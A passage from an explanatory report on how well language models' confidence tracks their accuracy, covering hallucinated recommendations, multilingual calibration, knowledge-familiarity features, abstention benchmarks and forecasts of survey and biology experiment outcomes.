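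Product catalogues give an even clearer example of flat confidence. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) had four models recommend ten items to each of about 300 users of a catalogue and give a confidence for each item, then checked whether the items existed. Between 97% and 99% did in a film catalogue, but only 39% to 51% did in Amazon's toy catalogue. Average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% for every model and catalogue, so all four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys.

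In the toy catalogue, results were worse for users whose next choice was an unpopular item. The share of recommended items that existed fell from 52% to 28% for Mistral Large and from 50% to 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the models' average confidence hardly changed. Discarding the least confident recommendations reduced the share of invented items by at most 1.65 percentage points in any catalogue.

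But Ravikumar suspects that the models rated how well an item would suit the user, not whether it existed. When he changed the prompt to refer to the catalogue of local businesses he was testing, Llama's average confidence rose from 75% to 86% and Claude's fell from 67% to 53%, although both then recommended more businesses that existed. The experiment is therefore better evidence against relying on a generic confidence score than evidence that the models can't recognise an invented toy.

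### The same questions in other languages

Translation allows a better-controlled comparison, because researchers can ask the same question in a language with a lot of training text and in one with little. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters from eight families, using exam questions in 15 languages and reading-comprehension questions in 122. They measured the model's confidence as the token probability of the chosen option.

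On the exam questions, every model discriminated less well on average outside English, and seven of the eight were less well calibrated. The ECE of Meta's LLaMA3 was 0.05 in English and averaged 0.23 in the other languages. LLaMA3 was mostly underconfident outside English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in every language tested, including English. So thin coverage can leave a model either underconfident or overconfident, depending on how developers trained it.

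LLaMA3's results in Yoruba show why ECE alone can mislead here. Its ECE was 0.08, far better than its 0.26 in German, but it got only 27% of the Yoruba questions right, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model can be calibrated without knowing any of the answers. LLaMA3's AUROC of 0.58 in Yoruba, where 0.5 is chance, better shows how little its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

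In November 2026, Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested newer and larger models in *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*. The 25 open models had 26 to 57 billion parameters, and developers had fine-tuned them to give a probability for each possible answer, for uses such as routing requests or blocking harmful ones. Across 13 other languages, accuracy was on average 3.5 percentage points lower than in English, and confidence was 1.8 points lower. In Tamil, accuracy was 7.8 points lower and confidence was 5.0 points lower.

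These differences matter to software that acts on a threshold, even though they look small. Du and colleagues set each model's threshold so that 95% of accepted English answers were right. At the same threshold, only 90% of accepted Tamil answers were right, twice the error rate. Raising the threshold restored 95% accuracy but cut the share of Tamil answers accepted from 80% to 60%. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was also weaker in Tamil, with an AUROC of 0.853 compared with 0.895 in English on the same questions.

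Confidence lagged behind accuracy on knowledge questions, where accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by only 3.3, but not on reasoning questions, where both fell by 1.4 points. This fits the idea that models are worse at detecting a missing fact than a difficult argument, though their starting accuracy also differed between the two sets of questions.

Differences between translations complicate these comparisons. In a separate test, Du and colleagues gave the models two versions of the same questions, one translated by people and one by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the machine translation in all 23 comparisons. In one Tamil reading test, using the machine translation reduced the gap with English from 15 points to 6. Machine translations may stay closer to the English wording, which would make a language, as people naturally write it, seem better covered than it is.

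Models can also express confidence in words. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, asked GPT-4o exam questions in five languages and had it include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm certain". When it expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. All five languages have plenty of text, and habits of speech differ between them. For instance, GPT-4o hedged most of its answers in Japanese, but bilingual speakers were also more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than in English.

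### Familiar names and missing facts

A model can lower its confidence on a thinly covered subject only if it has some internal sign that the subject is unfamiliar. In 2024 Javier Ferrando and colleagues found such signs in Google's Gemma 2 models using sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into features that each respond to a recognisable pattern. Some features were active for athletes, films, cities and songs that the model could recall facts about, and others were active for those it could not. Artificially activating an "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer questions about familiar names. Activating a "known" feature made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones.

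Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models. A group of "can't answer" features was active by default when a user asked a question. Features for known names suppressed that group, which let the model answer. Claude said basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but declined to answer the same question about Michael Batkin, an invented name. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin played chess.

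A model may recognize a person's name without having learned a particular fact about them, since the name may appear in thousands of documents and a list of their publications in only two. When the researchers asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it gave the title of a famous paper that he hadn't written. The name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, but the model apparently didn't recall any of his papers and produced a plausible one. If this explanation is right, the risk of a made-up answer is greatest for obscure questions about well-known subjects, because the default refusal should work for completely unknown ones.

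The same gap between familiarity and knowledge could explain some of the results on diseases and toys. A model has read a lot about seizures and well-known toy brands, even if it has read almost nothing about the specific disease or product. But nobody traced the internal features in those experiments, and both feature studies looked at short questions about names. The Anthropic researchers reported that their tracing method gave satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

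Zhou and colleagues measured confidence at each layer of the network by applying the final output step early. In English, calibration improved all the way to the last layer. In most other languages, it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 of LLaMA3's 32, and then got worse. The 70-billion-parameter version showed the same pattern. They suggest that the last layers adapt the output to English and make the confidence less reliable in other languages. A network with a poor final probability may therefore still have a better estimate in an earlier layer. Similarly, the 32-billion-parameter model had poor token probabilities on ultra-rare diseases, but its stated confidence was well ordered.

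### Difficulty without thin coverage

People are also most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. *Confidence biases and learning among intuitive Bayesians* (2017) describes an experiment in which participants underestimated their chances of passing the first, easy level of a task, which 87% passed, and overestimated their chances at the harder levels. A simple explanation is that people only partly notice how hard a question is, so their confidence changes less than their accuracy as questions get harder or easier. This would happen even if rare subjects posed no special problem.

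In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) report a preregistered test of whether difficulty alone has this effect on models. They told 11 models a person's sex and the age the person had reached, and asked for a guess at the age of death and the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the true probability. The subject stays the same and only the difficulty changes. The models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, so ignorance of life expectancy was not the main problem.

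The models were underconfident on the easiest version and very overconfident on the hardest. They gave themselves an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, and were right 92.0% of the time. They gave themselves a 34.2% chance of being within one year, and were right 9.6% of the time. Confidence fell by about 46 percentage points from the easiest version to the hardest, while accuracy fell by about 82.

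The table compares this with the results on thin coverage. The last column gives the fraction of the drop in accuracy that was not matched by a drop in confidence. A value of 0 means that confidence fell as much as accuracy, and 1 means that it didn't fall at all. The confidence figures for facts and diseases are estimates that assume all the calibration error was overconfidence.

| Comparison | Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Share not followed |
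|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common to rare facts | GPT-5 mini | 60% to 30% | 67% to 50% | 0.43 |
| Common to rare facts | GPT-4o mini | 54% to 21% | 80% to 69% | 0.66 |
| Less rare to ultra-rare diseases | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 41% to 4% | 83% to 77% | 0.85 |
| Popular to unpopular toys | Mistral Large | 52% to 28% | almost unchanged | about 1 |
| English to Tamil | 25 fine-tuned models | down 7.8 points | down 5.0 points | 0.35 |
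| Age at death, within 20 years to within 1 | 11 models | 92% to 10% | 81% to 34% | 0.44 |

The result for age at death falls within the range of the others, even though no subject became rarer. A rise in overconfidence on rare subjects therefore does not by itself show that thin coverage does more than make questions harder. The underconfidence about films also fits the hard–easy effect, since almost every film the models recommended existed.

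The averages over all 11 models combine two groups that differed greatly, however. Michael and colleagues measured how much overconfidence rose with difficulty, on a scale where 0 means that confidence falls as much as accuracy does and 1 means that confidence doesn't change. The six ordinary chat models averaged 0.73, and Claude Haiku 3 scored almost exactly 1. The five models marketed as reasoning models averaged only 0.17. GPT-5 mini also reasons before answering, and its 0.43 on rare facts is well above that. This comparison is only suggestive, because GPT-5 mini wasn't one of the 11 models and the two tasks have little in common.

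There is a good reason to expect the difference, though. In the age test, a model can work out from the question, with a little reasoning, that nobody can predict a death to within a year. But a question about an obscure film director looks just like one about a famous director, so the model has to rely on its internal sense of familiarity. More reasoning may not help much if the model never learned the relevant fact and nothing in the question hints at that gap.

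The designs differ in how well they separate coverage from difficulty. Sorting questions by popularity, as in the tests on facts and toys, does not separate them at all. The age test changes difficulty while keeping the subject fixed, so it shows what difficulty alone can do. Translation keeps the question fixed and changes the amount of text in the language, although a bad translation can make the question itself harder. Retraining a model without certain documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did, separates the two better still. If researchers also recorded the model's confidence before and after retraining, they could see directly whether confidence fell as much as accuracy.

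The disease study also tested a simple program that matches a patient's findings against standard disease profiles. It ranked the right disease first for 31% of patients with less rare diseases and 26% of those with ultra-rare ones. The ultra-rare cases were not much harder for a method that had the relevant profiles, which suggests that the language models lacked knowledge. But many of the profiles draw on the same publications as the patient records. With the strictest control for this overlap, the program's accuracy was 6% for the less rare diseases and 5% for the ultra-rare ones. These figures are still close, but they are too low to be good evidence of how hard the cases are.

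### Wrong answers and abstention in current models

Two models with the same knowledge can differ greatly in how often they state falsehoods. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about a wide range of people, places and things, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama declined to answer about 31% of the time and was wrong 30% of the time, while Gemma declined less than 3% of the time and was wrong 59%.

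The company Artificial Analysis tracks this trade-off in the newest models. Its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), tests models on difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software, without a search tool. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so declining to answer doesn't lower it. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above zero.

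By October 2026 the top score was 54, on a revised version of the test that had dropped questions most models could already answer. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had that score and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had 46. Claude knew more, with 68% of answers right, the highest of any model. The published scores imply these approximate results:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
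|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |

When Claude didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about 70% of the time. Artificial Analysis calls this the hallucination rate. It was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both Google models. A low rate alone doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis found was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters.

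Which of the two models is better depends on how much an error matters to the user. The net score's one-point penalty for an error suits a user who needs to be only 50% sure of an answer. For a user who needs to be 90% sure, the penalty would be nine points, and Gemini would score about 18 and Claude about −130. Claude might do better if the prompt told it about the larger penalty, but users don't usually mention a penalty when they ask an ordinary question.

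Developers' own figures need more caution. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. A revision a few hours after the early versions lowered the reported hallucination rate from 4.2% to 2% for Astra and from 12.2% to 9.4% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimates. Even if they are, they aren't comparable with the rates from Artificial Analysis, which come from questions chosen to be hard for leading models.

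Some of the worst results in small models don't carry over to larger or newer ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnosed ultra-rare diseases at least four times as often as any of the eight small models, and the hard–easy effect largely disappeared in reasoning models when the difficulty was visible. LLaMA3 was heavily underconfident outside English, but the larger models of 2026 were slightly overconfident on average. Size is only part of the explanation. In Tamil, the eight models built on Alibaba's Qwen3.8, with 27 billion parameters, lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy, while those built on Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion, lost about 4 on average. The training data or methods must have mattered more than the small difference in size.

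When models lack knowledge, their confidence tends to fall less than their accuracy. This gap has appeared in a wider range of models, including GPT-5 mini and the 25 fine-tuned models of November 2026, so it is more likely to persist. The Artificial Analysis benchmark can't show whether the gap persists in the strongest models, because it records whether a model answered, not how confident it was. A model could decline to answer when it should and still state 90% confidence in both a rare diagnosis and the name of a capital city.

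## Tests on predicting the results of experiments

If a model has absorbed the success rate in published papers, it should expect too many experiments to work and overestimate their effects. Researchers can look for this optimism by asking a model to predict results that became public only after its developer collected the training text. As the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses showed, a model can be perfectly calibrated on published papers and still be far too optimistic about all the tests that were run. A fair test therefore also needs experiments chosen regardless of their results.

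### Survey experiments

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues assembled 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative American samples. In a typical experiment of this kind, researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. The team gave GPT-4 the message, the survey question and a description of an imaginary respondent, and had it estimate how that person would answer. The predicted effect was the difference between the average simulated answers of two groups.

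In the working paper, predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Human forecasters did no better. The final version, published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. The correlation stayed high for studies that nobody had published or posted online by GPT-4's training cutoff, so memory of the results can't explain it.

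However, GPT-4's predicted effects were around twice as large as the real ones, according to Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology who wrote a commentary on the *Nature* version. A correlation doesn't measure this kind of error. If three messages raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1.

This overestimate wouldn't hurt a campaign that only wants the best message, but it would seriously mislead a researcher planning a study, because the sample needed to detect an effect is inversely proportional to the square of its size. Planning for an effect twice as large as the real one means recruiting a quarter of the people needed. A study designed to have 80% power would then have about 29%, and would probably produce a null result that goes unpublished.

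Halving every prediction would correct the average, but the team knew to halve them only because it had the real results. The right correction may also differ between subjects. In a second collection of 15 megastudies (very large experiments that test many treatments at once), with 606 effects, the correlations were lower, though comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. Bickley also notes that averaging the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

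An inflated literature could explain the doubling, since selective publication can more than double the apparent size of a small effect, as discussed in the section on the published record. But the same error could have other causes. For example, people skim survey messages and forget them, whereas a model processes every word just before it answers, so simulated respondents may react more strongly than real ones. Comparing topics could help separate these explanations. If publication bias is the cause, the exaggeration should be largest in topics where publication is most selective.

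GPT-4 has also produced effects where people showed none. *Can AI replace human subjects?* (2024) replicates 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants and reports significant results from the model for some experiments whose original findings were null. According to the summary in *The AI interviewer*, GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another.

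These false positives may come from low variation between simulated participants rather than from optimism. A significance test compares an effect with the variation between participants, so when participants vary less, even a trivial difference between two groups can be significant. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) cites earlier evidence that simulated respondents vary less than real people. To find out whether a model expects too many successes, it is therefore better to ask it for the probability that the human study will succeed than to run a simulated study and test the result for significance.

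Even a high score on predicting success should be compared with the base rate. *The AI interviewer* also mentions an accuracy of about 78% on 276 economics field experiments. If 78% of those experiments had the same kind of result, a model could match that accuracy by giving the same answer every time.

### Realistic answers and wrong effects

Companies and researchers want to use simulated respondents where no experiment has been run. They can't check the predicted effects there, so they usually check whether the simulated answers resemble people's real answers. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) point out in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when such simulations support valid conclusions about human behaviour.

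Realistic answers don't guarantee accurate effects. Suppose average support for a policy is 50 on a 100-point scale without a message and 53 with it. A simulation that gives 60 and 63 misses both averages by 10 points but gets the 3-point effect right. One that gives 50 and 58 is closer to the real answers, but its 8-point effect is more than two and a half times the real one.

Li and Ji tested this on a climate psychology experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries and 11 interventions. They used three small, older models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) to simulate each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and action for the environment. For comparison, they fitted two simple regressions to the human data.

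The models predicted individual answers almost as well as the regressions did, with an average error of 24 to 26 points compared with 23 to 24. But on the effects of the interventions, their error was about twice that of the regressions, at 8.7 to 9.4 points compared with 4.3 to 4.4. A check of the answers alone would therefore have missed most of the difference. The regressions had the advantage of being fitted to real responses to this kind of survey, which a user of simulated respondents usually wouldn't have.

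Li and Ji looked for the most realistic prompt, meaning the one that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a user without experimental results would have to do. The prompt they found, which included examples from similar respondents, increased the error on effects in eight of nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude 3 Haiku's predictions of action, the error rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A different prompt, which had the models reason from a psychological theory about values and norms, reduced the error in eight of the nine combinations, but a user choosing by realism would not have picked it because its results on that measure were mixed.

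The countries with the most realistic simulated answers weren't reliably the ones with the most accurate simulated effects. The correlation between the error in the answers and the error in the effects was 0.10, and Li and Ji found no consistent relationship in two further experiments, covering 12 and 27 countries.

The models erred partly because they linked belief and behaviour too closely. The correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11 among the real participants, but in GPT-4o mini's simulated answers it was 0.39 with the basic prompt and 0.75 with the prompt based on theory. Editing a message to make it less persuasive generally lowered the model's predicted effect on attitudes, but its predictions for behaviour moved in no consistent direction. Adding to the prompt that behaviour changes more slowly than attitudes improved the predictions for one intervention,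 barely changed them for another and made them worse for a third.

The *Nature* study compared predicted effects with real effects, so this criticism doesn't apply to its main result, but it does apply to anyone who takes that result as a reason to trust a simulation in a new setting because the answers look right. Tests on three small models can't show how well the best current ones would do, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

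### Predictions for newly published papers

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions that specialists wrote from physics, chemistry and biology studies that came out after March 2025. Each question describes an experiment's setup and measurements and asks for the outcome as a multiple choice, a number or a short explanation. Writing and checking the questions took experts 7,380 hours. A separate group of experts answered them for comparison.

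The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and the experts about 20%. The models included Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which developers have since replaced with stronger ones, so the scores are probably out of date. Any leak of the papers into the training text would have raised the models' scores, so it can't explain why they were low.

The experts and the models also rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least predictable to about 80% on those they rated most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave, and their stated confidence didn't track their accuracy either.

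In this report's terms, this is mainly a difference in discrimination, though Sehwag and colleagues describe it as one in calibration. A feasibility rating is not a probability, so it can't be a number of points too high or too low. Unlike the models, the experts could tell which questions they would get right. The questions they answered with 80% accuracy must have been few, because their overall accuracy was 20%. If no group of questions fell below 5% accuracy, at most a fifth of the questions could have been at 80%.

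A laboratory would still much prefer the experts, because it could run the experiments they call unpredictable and rely on their forecasts for the rest. The models' ratings don't help it decide which experiments to run. A possible reason for this kind of advantage, given by Lee (2026) in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, is that senior scientists have spent years learning from failures that were never published. That would fit the result, but so would simpler explanations, such as an expert recognising a standard reaction whose outcome is obvious to anyone in the field.

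Background knowledge selected by experts improved the models' accuracy by about 3% on average. Background that the models wrote themselves often lowered their accuracy, and adding it to the experts' version usually removed some of the benefit. The models apparently introduced irrelevant facts or false assumptions and then relied on them.

*SciPredict* can't show whether the models were too optimistic. Many questions are about how large an outcome was or which of several things happened, so a wrong answer isn't necessarily an optimistic one. All the questions also come from studies that somebody chose to write up, and the question writers selected papers with clear outcomes. A model that predicted too many clear successes would therefore have had few chances to be wrong for that reason. The dates of the papers protect against memorisation but don't correct for this selection.

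### Plausible explanations for cells that did not respond

Large biological screens avoid most of the filter. A machine applies a drug to cells and measures the activity of thousands of genes at once, and the database keeps the genes that didn't respond along with those that did. Scientists still choose which drugs and cells to include.

*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used one such screen, Tahoe-100M, to test language models as "virtual cells." Each model was given a drug and a gene and reasoned step by step about the biology before predicting whether the drug would change the gene's activity in a line of melanoma cells. The correct answer was yes in 29.0% of cases, but several models answered yes more than 80% of the time, and one did so in 92.1% of the cases it answered.

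At that rate, at least two thirds of the yes answers were wrong, even if the model caught every real change. It could have been right in at most about 37% of cases, while answering no every time would have been right in 71%.

Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the way the prompts present the evidence. Drugs and genes share so many biological processes that a model can nearly always describe some route from one to the other. That explanation may be biologically sound but still a poor guide to whether the change will be large enough to detect in that cell line. Models may have picked up the habit of explaining effects from the literature, since researchers write many more explanations of effects they found than of effects that failed to appear. But Yuan and colleagues didn't test this, and they asked for a mechanism in the prompts, which may also have encouraged the habit.

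Some of the models' apparent ability to rank cases was also just knowledge of which genes respond to almost anything. Suppose gene X changes under 80% of drugs and gene Y under 10%. A forecaster who ignores the drug and always gives 80% for X and 10% for Y is perfectly calibrated and, with equal numbers of questions about each gene, has an AUROC of 0.85. This forecaster would be useless to a chemist who wants a drug that changes X, because every drug gets the same score for X.

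To remove this shortcut, Yuan and colleagues calculated the AUROC separately for each gene, so that only differences between drugs could help. The models' scores fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. On the combined data, a simple table of each gene's response rate to other drugs often did better than the models. A model can therefore get a high AUROC on untested cases by using general tendencies that people already know, without any insight into the particular case.

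To fix this, they gave the model examples of both outcomes. For each question, their method finds drugs that act in related ways and lists which of them changed the gene and which did not. On the drug data, a simple weighted vote over those examples, without any language model, raised the AUROC per gene from 0.50 to 0.57 with a limited set of known outcomes and to 0.63 with all of them. The vote reached about 0.70 on a second dataset of other interventions in four cell lines.

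Language models given the same examples answered yes at a rate much closer to the true one. The AUROC of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 0.365 to 0.862 on the combined data. That increase is less impressive than it looks, because the new prompt also stated how often each gene had responded before, and that information raises the combined AUROC.

### Forecasts that were too low

Larger models have made the opposite error on some of the same data. The research company Edison Scientific built EDB-Bio, a set of about 96,000 biological hypotheses with known results, for *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026). Tahoe-100M supplies hypotheses that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a type of cancer cell. DepMap, a project that switches off genes in cancer cells, supplies hypotheses that certain cells depend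 on a gene. The rest come from a catalogue of published links between genetic variants and human traits.

The model receives the hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments, such as what the same drug did in other cells, then gives a probability that the hypothesis is true. It never receives results from the experiment that tested the hypothesis. Tahoe-100M and DepMap include null measurements, but the catalogue contains only published results, so the third of the benchmark drawn from it has the same publication bias as the literature.

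Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with average AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were no better than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50%. Igoe and colleagues had selected the hypotheses so that exactly half were true, and the models' probabilities were too low on average.

Igoe and colleagues call this underconfidence, but "pessimism" would describe the error better, because the models weren't hesitant. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance to hypotheses that are true 35% of the time has too little confidence in the hypotheses and is also too sure that they are false.

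On the face of it, this contradicts the idea that models inherit the optimism of published papers. The contradiction shrinks once the base rate comes into the calculation. Bayes' rule for a forecast is

odds that the hypothesis is true = odds before the evidence × strength of the evidence.

The strength of evidence for a hypothesis is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true than if it were false. Suppose 20% of hypotheses of some kind are true, so the odds before any evidence are 1 to 4. If a tester balances the test set so that half its hypotheses are true, the odds start at 1 to 1. The same evidence should then lead to odds four times as high, even though the biology has not changed.

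Suppose also that the related experiments look encouraging for 70% of the true hypotheses and 20% of the false ones. A forecaster who uses this evidence has an AUROC of 0.75, like the two models. The table compares two forecasters who both interpret the evidence correctly, but one expects 20% of hypotheses to be true and the other expects 50%.

| Forecaster | Encouraging evidence | Discouraging evidence | Brier score if 20% are true | Brier score if 50% are true |
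|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expects 20% to be true | 47% | 9% | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Expects 50% to be true | 78% | 27% | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Ignores evidence, knows the base rate | Base rate | Base rate | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated on unselected hypotheses, but in the balanced test its Brier score is 0.25, the same as that of someone who ignores all the evidence. So a well-calibrated biologist who wasn't told that the test was balanced might get a Brier score no better than the base rate, together with an AUROC of about 0.75.

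That doesn't prove the two models were such forecasters. When Igoe and colleagues told them to start from a probability of 50%, their calibration improved only modestly and their discrimination got worse. If a low starting point had been the only fault, following the instruction would have multiplied all the odds by the same number, which would have corrected the probabilities without changing their ranking. So either the models couldn't follow the instruction properly or they had other faults.

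Every untrained model also overreacted to related results. Igoe and colleagues revealed these results one at a time and compared each change in a model's odds with the change that the outcomes justified. This comparison doesn't depend on the starting probability, so the balanced design can't explain the overreaction. The worst was Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, when it answered without reasoning first. When it raised its odds tenfold, raising them by a factor of about 1.35 would have been right on average. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overreacted less, but still clearly.

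The models also gave some kinds of evidence the wrong weight. In the Tahoe-100M questions, every model underweighted results from other drugs that work by the same mechanism. Claude Opus 5 gave more weight to broad summaries of a drug's effects across all genes than to measurements directly relevant to the hypothesis.

The base rate explains only part of the difference from Yuan and colleagues' results. A fixed forecast looks lower on a test with 50% true cases than on one with 29%, but a model that expected few changes would not answer yes 92% of the time. Yuan and colleagues asked small models to explain a possible mechanism and then answer yes or no, while EDB-Bio had much larger models read actual results, including unfavourable ones, and give a number. EDB-Bio's claims were also narrower, because a drug had to change a gene in the stated direction and by more than a minimum amount. Any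 of these differences could have made the models in EDB-Bio less inclined to expect success.

A model can overestimate the size of effects and still underestimate how often they occur, so GPT-4's exaggerated survey effects are not evidence that it predicts effects too often. To find out whether current models overestimate success in biology, a tester could take a random sample of Tahoe-100M or DepMap measurements, keep the natural share of positives, and ask the models for the probability that each result is positive.

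### What carried over to a new field

Igoe and colleagues then trained Qwen3 on the EDB-Bio hypotheses with proper scoring rules, which reward a model for honest probabilities. They call the resulting models Ibis0. One version is a classifier that outputs a probability directly instead of writing it out. Its Brier score was 0.177 and its AUROC 0.820, both better than those of the two commercial models. Two other versions, which write out a number, were better calibrated but ranked the hypotheses less well. After the training, reasoning before answering no longer gave an advantage.

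Igoe and colleagues fitted a curve that converts each stated probability into a corrected one. This method is simpler than the training and worked almost as well for calibration, but it left discrimination unchanged. Like the training, it needed hypotheses with known results.

The important test for questions beyond existing knowledge is a field in which the model has had no feedback. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the three sources and tested it on the third. It kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score for Tahoe-100M but only 26% for the catalogue of genetic links. They split the score into its parts and found that calibration had carried over to the new field but discrimination had not.

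That result is encouraging but weak evidence of calibration, because half the hypotheses in each of the three sources were true. A model that had learned only this could give probabilities near 50% in the new field and be well calibrated there without knowing anything about the field, just as a forecaster can be well calibrated by always giving the local frequency of rain. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that the balance may explain the result.

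The same habit could do harm in a real laboratory. In the example above, the forecaster who expects half of hypotheses to be true gives an average probability of 42% to a set in which only 20% are true. Its Brier score is 0.18, which is worse than the 0.16 it would get by forecasting 20% for every hypothesis. A better test of transfer would be to train a model on fields with different shares of true hypotheses, then test it on a field whose share it has to infer from the evidence.

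The failure of discrimination is easier to interpret. To rank hypotheses about genetic links, a model must have learned which kinds of related result predict them, and this model apparently didn't learn enough about that from two other branches of biology. The theorems on domain adaptation don't rule this out, because they give no guarantee when the rule that works in the old field fails in the new one.

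Igoe and colleagues also used Ibis0 to choose experiments. For each hypothesis, they hid the results of 16 related experiments and compared methods for choosing which to reveal first. Their own method generates possible results for each experiment, calculates how much they would change Ibis0's probability, and picks the experiment with the greatest expected reduction in uncertainty. Its first choice reduced uncertainty by 0.155 bits on average, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Models that were simply asked to choose achieved at most 0.062 bits, and random choice achieved 0.023.

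The comparison favours Ibis0 somewhat, because Igoe and colleagues measured uncertainty with the Ibis0 classifier's own probabilities for every method. The method did only slightly better than Claude Opus 5 on the probability given to the correct answer, which is closer to what a laboratory wants. It needed 30 to 40% fewer experiments than random choice to reach a given level. When asked directly which experiment to run, Ibis0 chose no better than the untrained models, so better probabilities helped only when a separate calculation used them.

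### A direct test of inherited optimism

None of these studies was designed to measure whether publication bias makes models expect success. Lee proposes an experiment that would. A researcher would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American register, and give several models only what was known at the start (the drug, disease, phase and design). The models would estimate each trial's chance of success, and the researcher would compare the estimates with the results. Lee expects the models to give high chances to trials that failed. The paper reports no results from the experiment.

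A trial register is a good source for this test because sponsors enter trials in it before the results exist. But restricting the sample to completed trials would bias it toward drugs that work, since sponsors stop some trials early when a drug doesn't seem to be working. Many completed trials are also old enough to appear in a model's training data. A better test would include the trials that stopped early and use only results that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

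Lee's proposed measures also need a small change. The AUROC can't reveal optimism because it depends only on the ranking of the forecasts. The spread of probabilities given to failed trials is also a poor test, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives those trials a chance above zero. If 10% of trials succeed and a forecaster gives each one 10%, the failed trials all have a 10% forecast even though the forecaster isn't optimistic. A better measure is the average forecast minus the share of trials that succeeded, calculated separately for each phase because early and late trials succeed at different rates.

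Lee's second experiment would vary which related trials models see before each forecast. They would see no examples, only successful trials, only failed trials, both, or both with an analysis of why the failures happened. Lee predicts that forecasts would be worse with only successful examples than with none, and best with the analysis of failures. The analysis would distinguish trials that failed because the sample was badly chosen from trials that tested the drug soundly and showed that it doesn't work.

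Yuan and colleagues' results on cells offer some support for showing models both successes and failures, since their models answered yes far less often when the prompt included related drugs that had had no effect. But their prompt also changed several other things, including the statement of how often each gene had responded before. Lee's design would show how much the failures contribute, as long as the total number of examples was the same across prompts.

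Lee also suggests comparing medical subfields. Trial registers and journals together show how much publication bias each subfield has, and the models' forecasts show how optimistic the models are about it. If the optimism came from the literature, it should be greater in subfields where journals omit more of the failures. If it didn't rise with publication bias, that would point to another cause, such as training that rewards encouraging answers. A positive correlation would be good evidence but not proof, because results may also be harder for anyone to predict in subfields where more failures go unpublished.

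## Tests on future events and on questions that cannot be answered

Forecasts of public events avoid some of the problems with forecasts of experiments. No training text can contain the result of next month's election, and the result becomes public whichever way it goes, so unpublished results can't bias the test. Testers can also ask new questions every few weeks and compare models with skilled humans, usually superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments.

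### Scoring forecasters on different questions

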